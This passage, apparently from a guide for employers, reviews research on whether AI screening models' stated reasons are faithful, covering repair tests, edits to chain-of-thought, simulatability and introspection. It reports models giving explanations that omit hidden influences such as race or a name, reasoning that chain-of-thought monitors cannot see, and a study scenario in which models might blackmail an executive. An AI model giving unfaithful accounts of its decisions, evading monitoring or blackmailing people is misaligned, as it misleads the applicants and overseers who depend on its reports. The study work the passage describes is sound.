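| Missing fact, at the rival or at the third candidate | 34 to 18 (p = 0.243) | 15 to 18 (p = 1.00) | 51 to 25 (p = 0.035) |
| Irrelevant sentence, at the rival or at the third candidate | 19 to 9 (p = 0.349) | 11 to 9 (p = 1.00) | 36 to 9 (p = 0.0008) |

In the first part, supplying the missing fact to the rival changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 25/7, or 3.57. This result held when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. But the other two parts did not confirm it, and the effect was small, at a net 18 items out of about 380.

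Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect an effect of the missing fact at the third candidate in the first part. That comparison failed, and the same comparison with six candidates succeeded only because of one model, Mistral-7B.

The strongest result involved an irrelevant sentence, not the missing fact. With six candidates, there were 36 items where attaching this sentence to the rival switched the choice to the rival, but attaching it to the third candidate did not switch the choice to that candidate. The reverse happened on 9 items. This may be because the rival was the runner-up. Before any edit, it had about twice the third candidate's probability, so a smaller increase could put it first. Rastogi could test this properly on only one model and reached no firm answer. A hiring test should put the placebo line in the same résumé and the same place as the repair, because a placebo in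 another applicant's résumé would not show how easily this applicant's result changes.

The irrelevant sentences were also odd. The one for *The Hole in the Wall* described the film as "the 39th season of the Segunda División de Chile", a football league. Among the third of items whose two sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio at the rival in the first part fell to 2.0, which chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.099, uncorrected). A placebo line should therefore make as much sense as the repair.

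Most repairs did not change the model's choice. In 594 items, the question depended on the order of two dates and the missing fact was a date. Supplying that date moved the choice to the rival answer in 59 of them. The stated reasons in the other items may still have been sound, because Rastogi repaired only wrong answers, and the model may have had other grounds for rejecting them.

In about 32% of the specific complaints, the model named something as missing that the profile contained. These cases have no defect to repair, and reading the file, the first step of the test, is enough to show that the stated reason is wrong. The reason could still be faithful if the model had overlooked the information.

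Software errors nearly changed the study's conclusions. An early version of the program that read the models' answers misread 17.1% of the responses Rastogi could check, recording a candidate as chosen when the model had just ruled it out. With those errors, six of the twelve comparisons would have passed the correction instead of four. A firm that automates its repair tests should compare a sample of the recorded decisions with what the model wrote.

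### Asking the model what would reverse its decision

A tester can also let the model propose the repair. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) includes an example in which Llama 2 70B, now an old model, said that a candidate was not a good fit for a senior software job. When asked to edit the résumé in five words or fewer so that it would say yes, the model changed a biology degree to one in computer science. It then approved the edited résumé in a new session. The test needs a new session because otherwise the earlier request would show which answer the user wants.

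Madsen and colleagues found that success depended on the model and the task. They also note that a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a differently worded request might have produced an edit that worked. But an applicant who asks once and gets a bad answer is still misled.

An edit can reverse a decision without being informative. The model might truthfully tell the applicant that it would have advanced her with ten years as head of a department, but she still wouldn't know the minimum it required. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) therefore measured whether the proposed edits were also small. Seven models used age and education to judge whether a person earned over $50,000, four features to judge whether a house cost over $1.5 million, and four other features to judge whether a patient had heart disease. The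 researchers ran every possible combination of values to find the smallest edit that would reverse each decision.

When asked only for an edit that would reverse the decision, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. When asked to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house allowed (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models usually changed too little to reverse the decision. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. On house prices, o3 succeeded in 40% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 10%. No model found the smallest possible edit in more than 32% of cases on any task.

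Unstable decisions do not explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, since the reasoning models could compare the sizes of edits almost perfectly. In 30 samples of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the edited case, and often wrote as if another model would decide. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

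Larger models do better on some tasks. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten older open models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in how often a model's edit reversed its own decision. But turning a good review into a bad one may be easier than finding a cut-off such as $1.5 million, because most readers would agree on which words to change, while the cut-off depends on the particular model. When the models named their reasons first, their edits reversed decisions no more reliably, though an employer could easily think they had improved because they were smaller and closer to what people had marked as important.

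Models also give poor advice about decisions made by written rules, even when they are given the rules. Arunkumar had three small models tell people exactly what to change after a denial. Following that advice exactly led to approval only 17% to 21% of the time. Explanations can still be useful in other ways, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that they help observers predict a model's decisions. But if the screening model tells the applicant that one year of supervising colleagues would have been enough, the firm should add that year to her résumé and run the model again before she relies on the answer.

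### Reading the result for one applicant

The table gives four possible outcomes of the repair test, as the number of runs out of 50 in which the applicant advances.

| Original | Placebo line | Management line | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 38 | With management experience, she would probably have advanced. |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | The missing experience counted, but something else still kept her out in most runs. |
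| 4 | 5 | 6 | The missing experience had no effect, or another defect was enough to reject her anyway. |
| 4 | 30 | 38 | Almost any added line helps, so the repair says little about management experience. |

The first outcome supports the rationale without proving it. It shows what the model would have done with a different résumé, but the gap or her name may also have counted against her in the original. Rastogi similarly says that the encyclopaedia experiment does not establish whether the stated reasons caused the original choices.

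In the third case, the firm should remove the gap as well. Suppose she then advances in 40 runs. If she also advances when the firm removes the gap without adding the management line, the gap caused the rejection and the stated reason was unsound. If she advances only when the firm makes both changes, either defect was enough to reject her. The stated reason was then true but incomplete, and an applicant who spent two years gaining management experience because of it would probably be rejected again.

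## What does cutting short or corrupting the written reasoning show?

A firm can also leave the résumé alone and change the model's reasoning about it, provided the model reasons before it decides and the firm can edit that text. Suppose the model wrote these four sentences about the team lead applicant before the word "Reject":

1. "The job involves leading a team of support agents."
2. "She has nine years of support experience."
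3. "None of her jobs involved managing people."
4. "I would not advance her."

If the firm deletes the last two sentences and the model still rejects her, the rejection did not depend on them.

### Four ways to interfere with the text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) introduced four tests of this kind. Each starts from a chain of thought the model has already written.

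1. **Early answering.** Cut the text after one of its sentences and ask for the answer at once. Repeat this for every possible cut, including one that leaves no text at all.
2. **Adding mistakes.** Have a second model put a mistake into one sentence, such as "She managed a team of six for two years". Delete everything after it, let the original model continue from there, and ask for the answer.
3. **Paraphrasing.** Have a second model reword the opening sentences without seeing the question, then let the original model finish. If its accuracy falls, the exact wording may have carried information that a reader could not see.
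4. **Filler tokens.** Replace the whole text with dots. This gives the model the same room to compute but no words to work with. If accuracy improves anyway, the model can do useful work that its reasoning need not describe.

In one example, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those people owned at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population owned at least four. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

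The firm cannot use any of these tests on the line the applicant received, because the model wrote that line after "Reject". It can test only reasoning that came before the answer, and only if it can edit that reasoning. This is possible with a model whose weights are public, but many vendors do not allow it. A summary of the reasoning is no substitute, because the model never used the summary to decide. The firm could ask a closed model to reason in its visible reply, then paste a shortened version into a new request. But the model might reason again out of sight before answering, which would undo the cut.

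### Reading an answer-change curve

Suppose the firm cuts the applicant's four sentences at every point and makes the model answer 50 times at each cut. The table shows the percentage of answers that match the original rejection for two invented results.

| Sentences kept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 40% |
| 1 | 96% | 38% |
| 2 | 92% | 30% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

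Model A rejects her almost as often without the reasoning as with it, so its curve is nearly flat. Model B becomes less likely to reject her after the sentence about her nine years of experience, and much more likely after the sentence about managing people. Model B had the résumé throughout, so her missing management experience could have affected its decision earlier, but writing the point down made a large difference. The fourth sentence adds little because it only states the conclusion.

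Lanham and colleagues summarise such a curve by the area over it, which is the average distance between the curve and 100%. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.04 for model A and 0.42 for model B. Their own curves average many chains of thought.

Small dips in the curves mean little, because a model's answer can change briefly and then change back. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3 models to answer after every sentence of reasoning. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, these brief changes happened about three times per chain. They therefore also smoothed the curves, accepting a new answer only once it had lasted for several sentences.

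### The original results

Lanham and colleagues tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters, large for 2023, on eight multiple-choice tasks. These are five of them:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area over curve, early answering | Area over curve, added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
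| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Completing a text | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time in algebra, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. On the logic questions, it raised accuracy by only one point, yet it affected the answers more than on any other task except algebra. An employer therefore can't assume that reasoning has no effect on a model's staffing choices just because it doesn't improve them.

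Larger models depended on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, models depended on their reasoning less when they were larger and when the sums were easier.

Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, and filler did not raise it. The filler result no longer holds for every model: in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), putting 50 counting tokens between the question and the answer raised Kimi K2's accuracy at adding two recalled facts from 27.3% to 35.6%. Evidently, some models can make progress on a problem without writing about it.

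### What reasoning models do

Even models trained to reason at length need less written reasoning for easy questions than for hard ones. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B answer before they had finished reasoning. They also gave the unfinished reasoning to a second model and asked whether the text had indicated an answer yet. On general knowledge questions, the early answers usually matched the final ones from the start, well before the second model could tell what the answer would be. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's early answers and the second model's readings improved at almost the same pace. The contrast between easy and hard questions was smaller for GPT-OSS.

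Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B changed its answer during reasoning in only 32% of queries. On average, it wrote another 760 tokens after its answer had settled. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could usually predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it wrote any reasoning.

How often reasoning changes a model's answer also depends on how the model was trained. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions where reasoning seldom improves accuracy, including common-sense and law-school admission questions. Reasoning changed the initial answer in 25% of cases for ordinary chat models, 24% for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, and 65% for smaller models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning.

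Inserted mistakes also change more answers on harder tasks. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted mistakes into reasoning that had led Gemma-2-9B to correct answers. The model then got 3.9% of school maths problems, 22.3% of general knowledge questions and 40.9% of hard reasoning tasks wrong. The difficulty of the task mattered far more than the kind of mistake. The kinds of mistake differed between the sets, so the researchers also tried numerical mistakes on harder arithmetic, and 64.5% of answers became wrong.

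Reasoning models often recover from edits to their written reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine open models on problems that all nine had solved. In most settings, the models still answered nearly every problem correctly in a majority of eight continuations. When a Wikipedia passage replaced one step of a maths problem, one model wrote, "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War", and returned to the problem.

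Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. By Lanham and colleagues' logic, this might mean the original wording contained hidden information. But the paraphrases also removed expressions of doubt, such as "let me check". The models continued in the same confident style and, in most cases, wrote much less. They may have lost accuracy because they stopped checking their work.

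### When the edit itself causes the result

Models rarely have to answer partway through their reasoning or after a row of dots, so a changed answer may reflect confusion rather than reliance on the reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B was good at multiplication without written reasoning. Filling the space before the answer with Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy slightly, but filling it with the names of animals or fruits cut accuracy to almost zero. A tester who replaced the model's reasoning with animal names would wrongly conclude that it needed the reasoning.

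Cutting the reasoning short has the advantage of adding no text the model didn't write, as *LIFT* (2025) points out. Inserting a wrong result can make a model look more dependent on its reasoning than it is. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), removing the last part of the reasoning changed fewer answers than putting a wrong value there, and the models often copied the wrong value.

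Inserting text that the model would be unlikely to write at that point can also hide an effect. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) placed models in fictional situations where they might blackmail an executive, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into their reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains of reasoning made little difference on average. Sentences the model had generated itself at that point had much larger effects, and some stopped the blackmail altogether.

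Macar and colleagues therefore prefer resampling. The firm would return to the point just before the third sentence, let the model continue many times, and compare the runs that raise the applicant's lack of management experience with those that don't. The firm would have to read each continuation to the end, because models often bring a deleted point back. For example, if the firm removes "None of her jobs involved managing people", the model's next sentence might be "However, she has never led a team".

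Even when used carefully, these tests may not identify a faithful explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) altered models' knowledge to know which of two explanations was faithful. All four of Lanham and colleagues' tests, and the three others they tried, often did no better than chance at identifying the faithful explanation.

### If the answer stays the same

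An unchanged answer does not show that the reasoning was invented. Model A may have described its reason correctly even if it didn't need to write it down to reach its answer, and Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the model has reached its conclusion can be faithful.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found cases where the written reasoning stated the cause of an answer but did little to produce that answer. They planted hints and tracked the models' confidence in the hinted answer as the reasoning progressed. When models trained by reinforcement learning followed a hint, their confidence was generally high from the start and stayed there, even when the reasoning openly credited the hint.

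The answer may also stay the same after an added mistake because the model noticed the mistake and corrected it, sometimes without saying so. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. A model's response to a mistake is also hard to classify. Jia and Mu had a model sort the continuations that reached the right answer into silent recoveries and open corrections. The sorting model labeled between 4% and 89% of them silent, depending on its instructions.

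### If the answer changes

If cutting short or corrupting the reasoning changes the answer, the text mattered, provided the edit didn't merely confuse the model. The text may still omit something that influenced the decision. In some of the smaller models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested, reasoning that never acknowledged a hint still led the model step by step towards the hinted answer.

Macar and colleagues found something similar in résumé screening. They gave Qwen3-8B eight IT-job prompts on which its decision varied between runs, restarted its reasoning from each sentence, and measured how each kind of sentence changed the chance of an interview. Calling a candidate overqualified lowered that chance. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect, because the earlier sentences had already determined the decision.

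They then compared the reasoning for the same résumés under the names of Black women and White men. Sentences that raised the chance of an interview tended to appear more often for the Black women. On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an estimated 77.5% of the names' effect on decisions, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Such reasoning would score well on an early-answering test, although it almost never mentions race or gender.

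### Does screening need written reasoning?

In 2025, Emmons and colleagues distinguished tasks that a model can do without written reasoning from tasks that require it. As Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Emmons and colleagues argued that earlier studies had found unfaithful reasoning in tasks that didn't require written reasoning, where the model could settle on an answer and then justify it. They argued that a reader can monitor a model's reasoning when the model needs the text to reach its answer.

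Screening résumés may often take no chain of calculations, as when a model notices that a résumé lists no management post. Choosing a suitable software tool from a fixed list also involves matching a request to a description, and when Datta and colleagues gave models this task, the models almost never changed their answer while reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of predictions about future events, found that immediate answers matched the usual reasoned answer on 67% of questions.

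But reasoning does affect some hiring decisions. In Karvonen and Marks' audit, racial gaps in interview rates disappeared in one setting when models wrote a sentence or two before deciding. Macar and colleagues deliberately used borderline résumés, with an average interview rate of 46%, and reasoning probably has more effect on such cases.

The firm can check whether the model needed its written reasoning to reject the applicant by making it decide 50 times without reasoning. If it rejects her about as often as before, it didn't need the text to reach that decision, and cutting the text short will reveal little. The rejections with and without reasoning could still have different causes. If it advances her much more often, the reasoning contributed to her rejection, and the firm can look for the sentence that changed the decision.

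Even necessary reasoning can omit an important factor. Bürger and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They selected cases where it had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without reasoning, so it could not have known the answer beforehand. They then removed one entry from the record at a time and compared how often it was right:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

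If the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it, $R$ is 0.2, so sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. $R$ averaged 19% across the cases where removing the patient's sex had a clear effect. The model almost never mentioned sex as a factor in its reasoning.

The researchers also tested whether the patient's sex affected only the final step. They took reasoning written without sex in the record, added that entry to the record at the point where the answer had stopped changing, and asked for the diagnosis. This produced only about 7% of the full effect, so most of the influence had come through reasoning that did not mention it.

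Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model may have to mention a factor only when using that factor itself takes many steps. A model might need many steps to convert an unfamiliar laboratory value, for example, but it can react to a name on a résumé without them. A harder screening task could therefore make the model depend on its written reasoning without making it any more likely to mention the applicant's name.

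## Does the reason let an observer predict the model's other decisions?

If the model rejected the team lead applicant because she had never managed people, its decisions about similar applicants should follow a pattern. Someone with the same background who had run a team should do better, and someone who differed only in having no career gap should not. Anyone who learns the reason should therefore get better at guessing the model's other decisions. Researchers call this simulatability, and test it in four steps:

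1. Show an observer the applicant's résumé, the decision and a second, similar résumé, and ask what the model will decide about the second.
2. Ask again after adding the reason for the first decision.
3. Run the model on the second résumé to see which guess was right.
4. Repeat this for many pairs, and compare the observer's accuracy with and without the reasons.

The observer can be a person or another language model. In this test, the second résumé can differ both in what the reason names and in what it leaves out, whereas a repair test changes only what the reason names. This test can therefore expose incomplete reasons as well as unsound ones.

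### Reasons that give the answer away

Early tests asked observers to predict the same decision that the reason explained. Such tests are too easy, because anyone who reads "no experience managing people" can guess that the model rejected the job applicant. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) called this problem leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They estimated that explanations written by people revealed the answer about 85% of the time on common-sense questions, and 97% of the time when the task was to judge how two sentences were related.

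To correct for this, they separated the explanations that gave away the answer from those that did not. Within each group, they measured how much the explanations improved the observer's accuracy over seeing the question alone. They then gave the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 90 explanations out of 100 leak the answer and raise the observer's accuracy by 2 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The plain average is a gain of 0.8 points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is −4. One of the small models in the study showed a similar pattern. An observer who read its explanations predicted 93.7% of its answers on the sentence task, yet the adjusted score was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead. People's ratings did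 not reveal such problems. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, avoided leakage by asking about other inputs. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, an observer should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The researchers scored explanations on precision and generality. Precision is the share of related questions on which the observer's inference matches the model's answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity of those questions, so it is higher when they are more varied. "All birds can fly" covers more varied questions than "eagles have strong wings", but its precision falls if the model answers that penguins can't fly.

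GPT-4, now an old model, said a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because people in a mostly Muslim country seldom eat pork. An observer would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly would not be hard to find. Across yes-or-no questions, predictions based on its explanations were right 81% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained afterwards. How often the predictions were right had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations.

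A precision of 80% is hard to interpret, because guessing would give about 50% and the main experiment had no comparison without explanations. The content of the explanations did matter, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when Chen and colleagues made models justify the answer they had not chosen. *ALMANACS* (2023) did include such a comparison, and found that none of four kinds of explanation improved predictions on average for the two small models it tested.

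### Measuring the gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* both tests explanations on other cases and compares the results with a baseline. The researchers took records from six public datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank customers and employees who might resign. They paired each record with another that differed in at most two features. A seventh set contained road dilemmas for self-driving cars. They used 1,000 pairs from each set, or 7,000 in all.

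Eighteen models from 2025 answered the questions and explained their answers. Five predictor models then guessed each model's answer to the second case in a pair, once without the explanation of the first answer and once with it. If $A$ is the predictors' accuracy, the normalised simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

The denominator is the largest possible improvement. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, that is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the score is 0.30. A rise from 50% to 65% gives the same score. A score of 1 means that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means that they lowered accuracy.

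Explanations helped predict the other decisions of all 18 models, with gains from 11% for the smallest to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows five of these models. Its last column gives the share of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
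| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations improved with size among the Qwen models, but not among the commercial ones. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

Much of the benefit came from reducing how often predictors wrongly expected the model's answer to change. When the model gave the same answer to both cases, predictors expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. An observer who sees two résumés that differ in one respect may assume the difference matters, and a reason focused on something else can correct that assumption.

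The two strongest predictors already guessed well without explanations, so they gained only about 5 points from them, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. The same explanations can therefore look more useful in a test that uses a weak predictor.

Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only some of the remaining errors. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always predicted the model's most likely answer. For Gemma 3 27B, this predictor would have reached a gain of 91%, compared with 35% for the explanations.

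### Explanations that misled every predictor

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The label is a little too strong, because it also covers cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation.

In one dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping the current course is "generally preferred over swerving". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, after citing a principle against actively causing harm. A reader who trusted either explanation would have expected the car to stay on course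 both times. Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance, but two models made the same one.

In an example closer to hiring, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White, never-married woman in an executive job earned over $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It then predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job, education and hours did not. Its explanation for the first prediction had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Since both differed, the pair doesn't show which of them mattered.

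To find out where such failures clustered, the researchers calculated a relative risk for each feature:

$$\text{RR} = \frac{P(\text{misleading} \mid \text{feature differs})}{P(\text{misleading} \mid \text{feature is the same})}$$

Protected attributes mostly did not have unusually high ratios. In the income data, the ratio was about 1.0 for race, sex and age, and higher for education and occupation. In the breast cancer data, it was highest for radiation therapy, at 1.83. The researchers conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used task-relevant features, and were not hiding social bias.

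This is reassuring about large hidden biases but not small ones. Suppose 7% of explanations are misleading when two applicants have the same race, and an unmentioned effect of race adds one percentage point when their races differ. The ratio is then 8/7, or 1.14, which is easy to mistake for no effect. The paired-applicant audits found unmentioned effects of only a few percentage points. Scores were also low on the two sets of questions that dealt most directly with social groups. The average gain on the road dilemmas was 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes, and Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its road choices scored −30%. On a test of social stereotypes, the gains were 9% and 3% for the two models tested.

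### Does a model know something special about itself?

A sensible explanation might help an observer predict a model's decisions even if another model wrote it. The researchers checked this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This resembles the control suggested for recruiters' ratings, in which a second model explains a decision it did not make.

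| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, predictors did better with a model's own explanations than with another model's, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would resign. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low pay for someone of her age and education. For a similar employee with a higher degree and longer service, GPT-5.2 no longer predicted a resignation, but Sonnet still did. All five predictors correctly guessed each model's second answer when they read that model's explanation, and all five guessed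 wrong when they read the other model's.

But the table also shows that another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the gain. So a different model, given only the case and the answer, could supply most of the information that helped the predictors.

The researchers attribute the remainder to privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outsider can't learn from its inputs and outputs. A model could get some of this information from its own hidden reasoning, but the Gemma models did no such reasoning and still had a small advantage. A simpler possibility is that some explanations may have influenced the answers they explained, because the models wrote the explanation before the answer in a random share of cases.

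Other evidence is mixed. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model trained to explain its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained to explain the first. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could succeed by working out what it would answer and reporting that, without insight into how it reached the answer. In the experiments it examines, a simple statistical classifier given only a numerical encoding of the input matched the models' reports about themselves.

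If a screening model's own reasons predict its decisions only slightly better than reasons from another source do, the employer should not treat the model's reasons as special evidence of how it decides.

### People gain less than models do

The observers in these comparisons were mostly models, but the recipient of a rejection is a person. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question and guessed its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it.

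Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct guesses in 700, a difference too small to rule out chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may come from seeing each question twice, but an explanation that adds much more confidence than accuracy could easily mislead an applicant.

The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the second question. They could mislead people when they contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail. For example, one volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

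Language models in the same role gained far more, about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, partly because they started lower. On one type of question, the weaker judge was right only 41% of the time without explanations, which is worse than guessing. On the questions that people also answered, the model judge and the human made the same prediction only about 60% of the time. A good score from model observers is therefore weak evidence that a reason would help an applicant.

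### Which explanations predict best

Explanations can also come from outside the model. Attribution methods change or remove parts of the input to measure how much each part affected the answer, and software can turn the result into a sentence. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared these sentences with explanations written by three small open models. Each model answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of exactly correct predictions.

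| Explanation | Gain in points, across three models |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's explanation after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The influential evidence, rewritten fluently by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Quoting the influential sentence helped observers predict the model's other decisions much more than the model's own post-hoc explanation did, the kind the applicant received. Fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit, so a clumsy report of what affected a decision may be more useful than a polished one.

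The reasoning improved predictions the most. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2, so most of the benefit did not come from revealing how a particular model worked. The reasoning probably drew the predictor's attention to facts in the passage that any model would use. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by contrast, explanations written for the user improved predictions more than the reasoning did for the Qwen models. The reasoning there was about five times as long, and the predictors may have had trouble finding the important parts.

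In a similar test, Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and asked it to predict whether a specific edit to the prompt would change another model's behaviour. Adding written descriptions of that model's internal activity, produced by three different tools, did not improve the predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other.

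### How a good score can mislead

An observer may predict the model's decisions correctly because they know the task. Most recruiters would guess that a model screening for team leads prefers people who have led teams. Comparing the observer's accuracy with and without the stated reason accounts for knowledge they would have used anyway. But the reason can also prompt them to notice something about the task they would otherwise have missed, so the test also needs a comparison with another model's explanation.

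Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a stricter control. They kept only cases where the predictor and the tested model disagreed about the correct answer, so a predictor that just gave its own answer would be wrong. A firm could similarly choose résumés on which its recruiters disagree with the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) goes further than is possible with real job applications. It uses a task in which ordinary knowledge doesn't help, so anyone who predicts better than chance must have learned something about the system's rule.

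A high average can also hide a rare influence. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 pairs of résumés, and the stated reasons describe the model's criteria perfectly except that they never mention the applicant's name, which reverses the decision in 20 pairs. If observers are right 80% of the time without the reasons and 98% with them, the gain is still 0.90, far above anything measured so far. If the two résumés in each pair always had the same name, the gain could be 1.

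An observer can also predict decisions well from a reason that names the wrong feature, if that feature tends to occur with the one the model used. For example, if applicants with career gaps also tend to lack management experience, an observer told that the model rejects people for lacking management experience will correctly predict many rejections that the gap caused. Test cases drawn from real records are realistic, but they contain many such overlaps.

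A truthful reason can score badly too. If every observer already assumes that management experience matters, reading that it did won't help them predict other decisions. In one road dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the two were equivalent. This may have been accurate, but it gets no credit on the test, since checking it would require running the model many times. A screening model that correctly reported that its decision was nearly random would get no credit either.

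### From the model's score to one applicant

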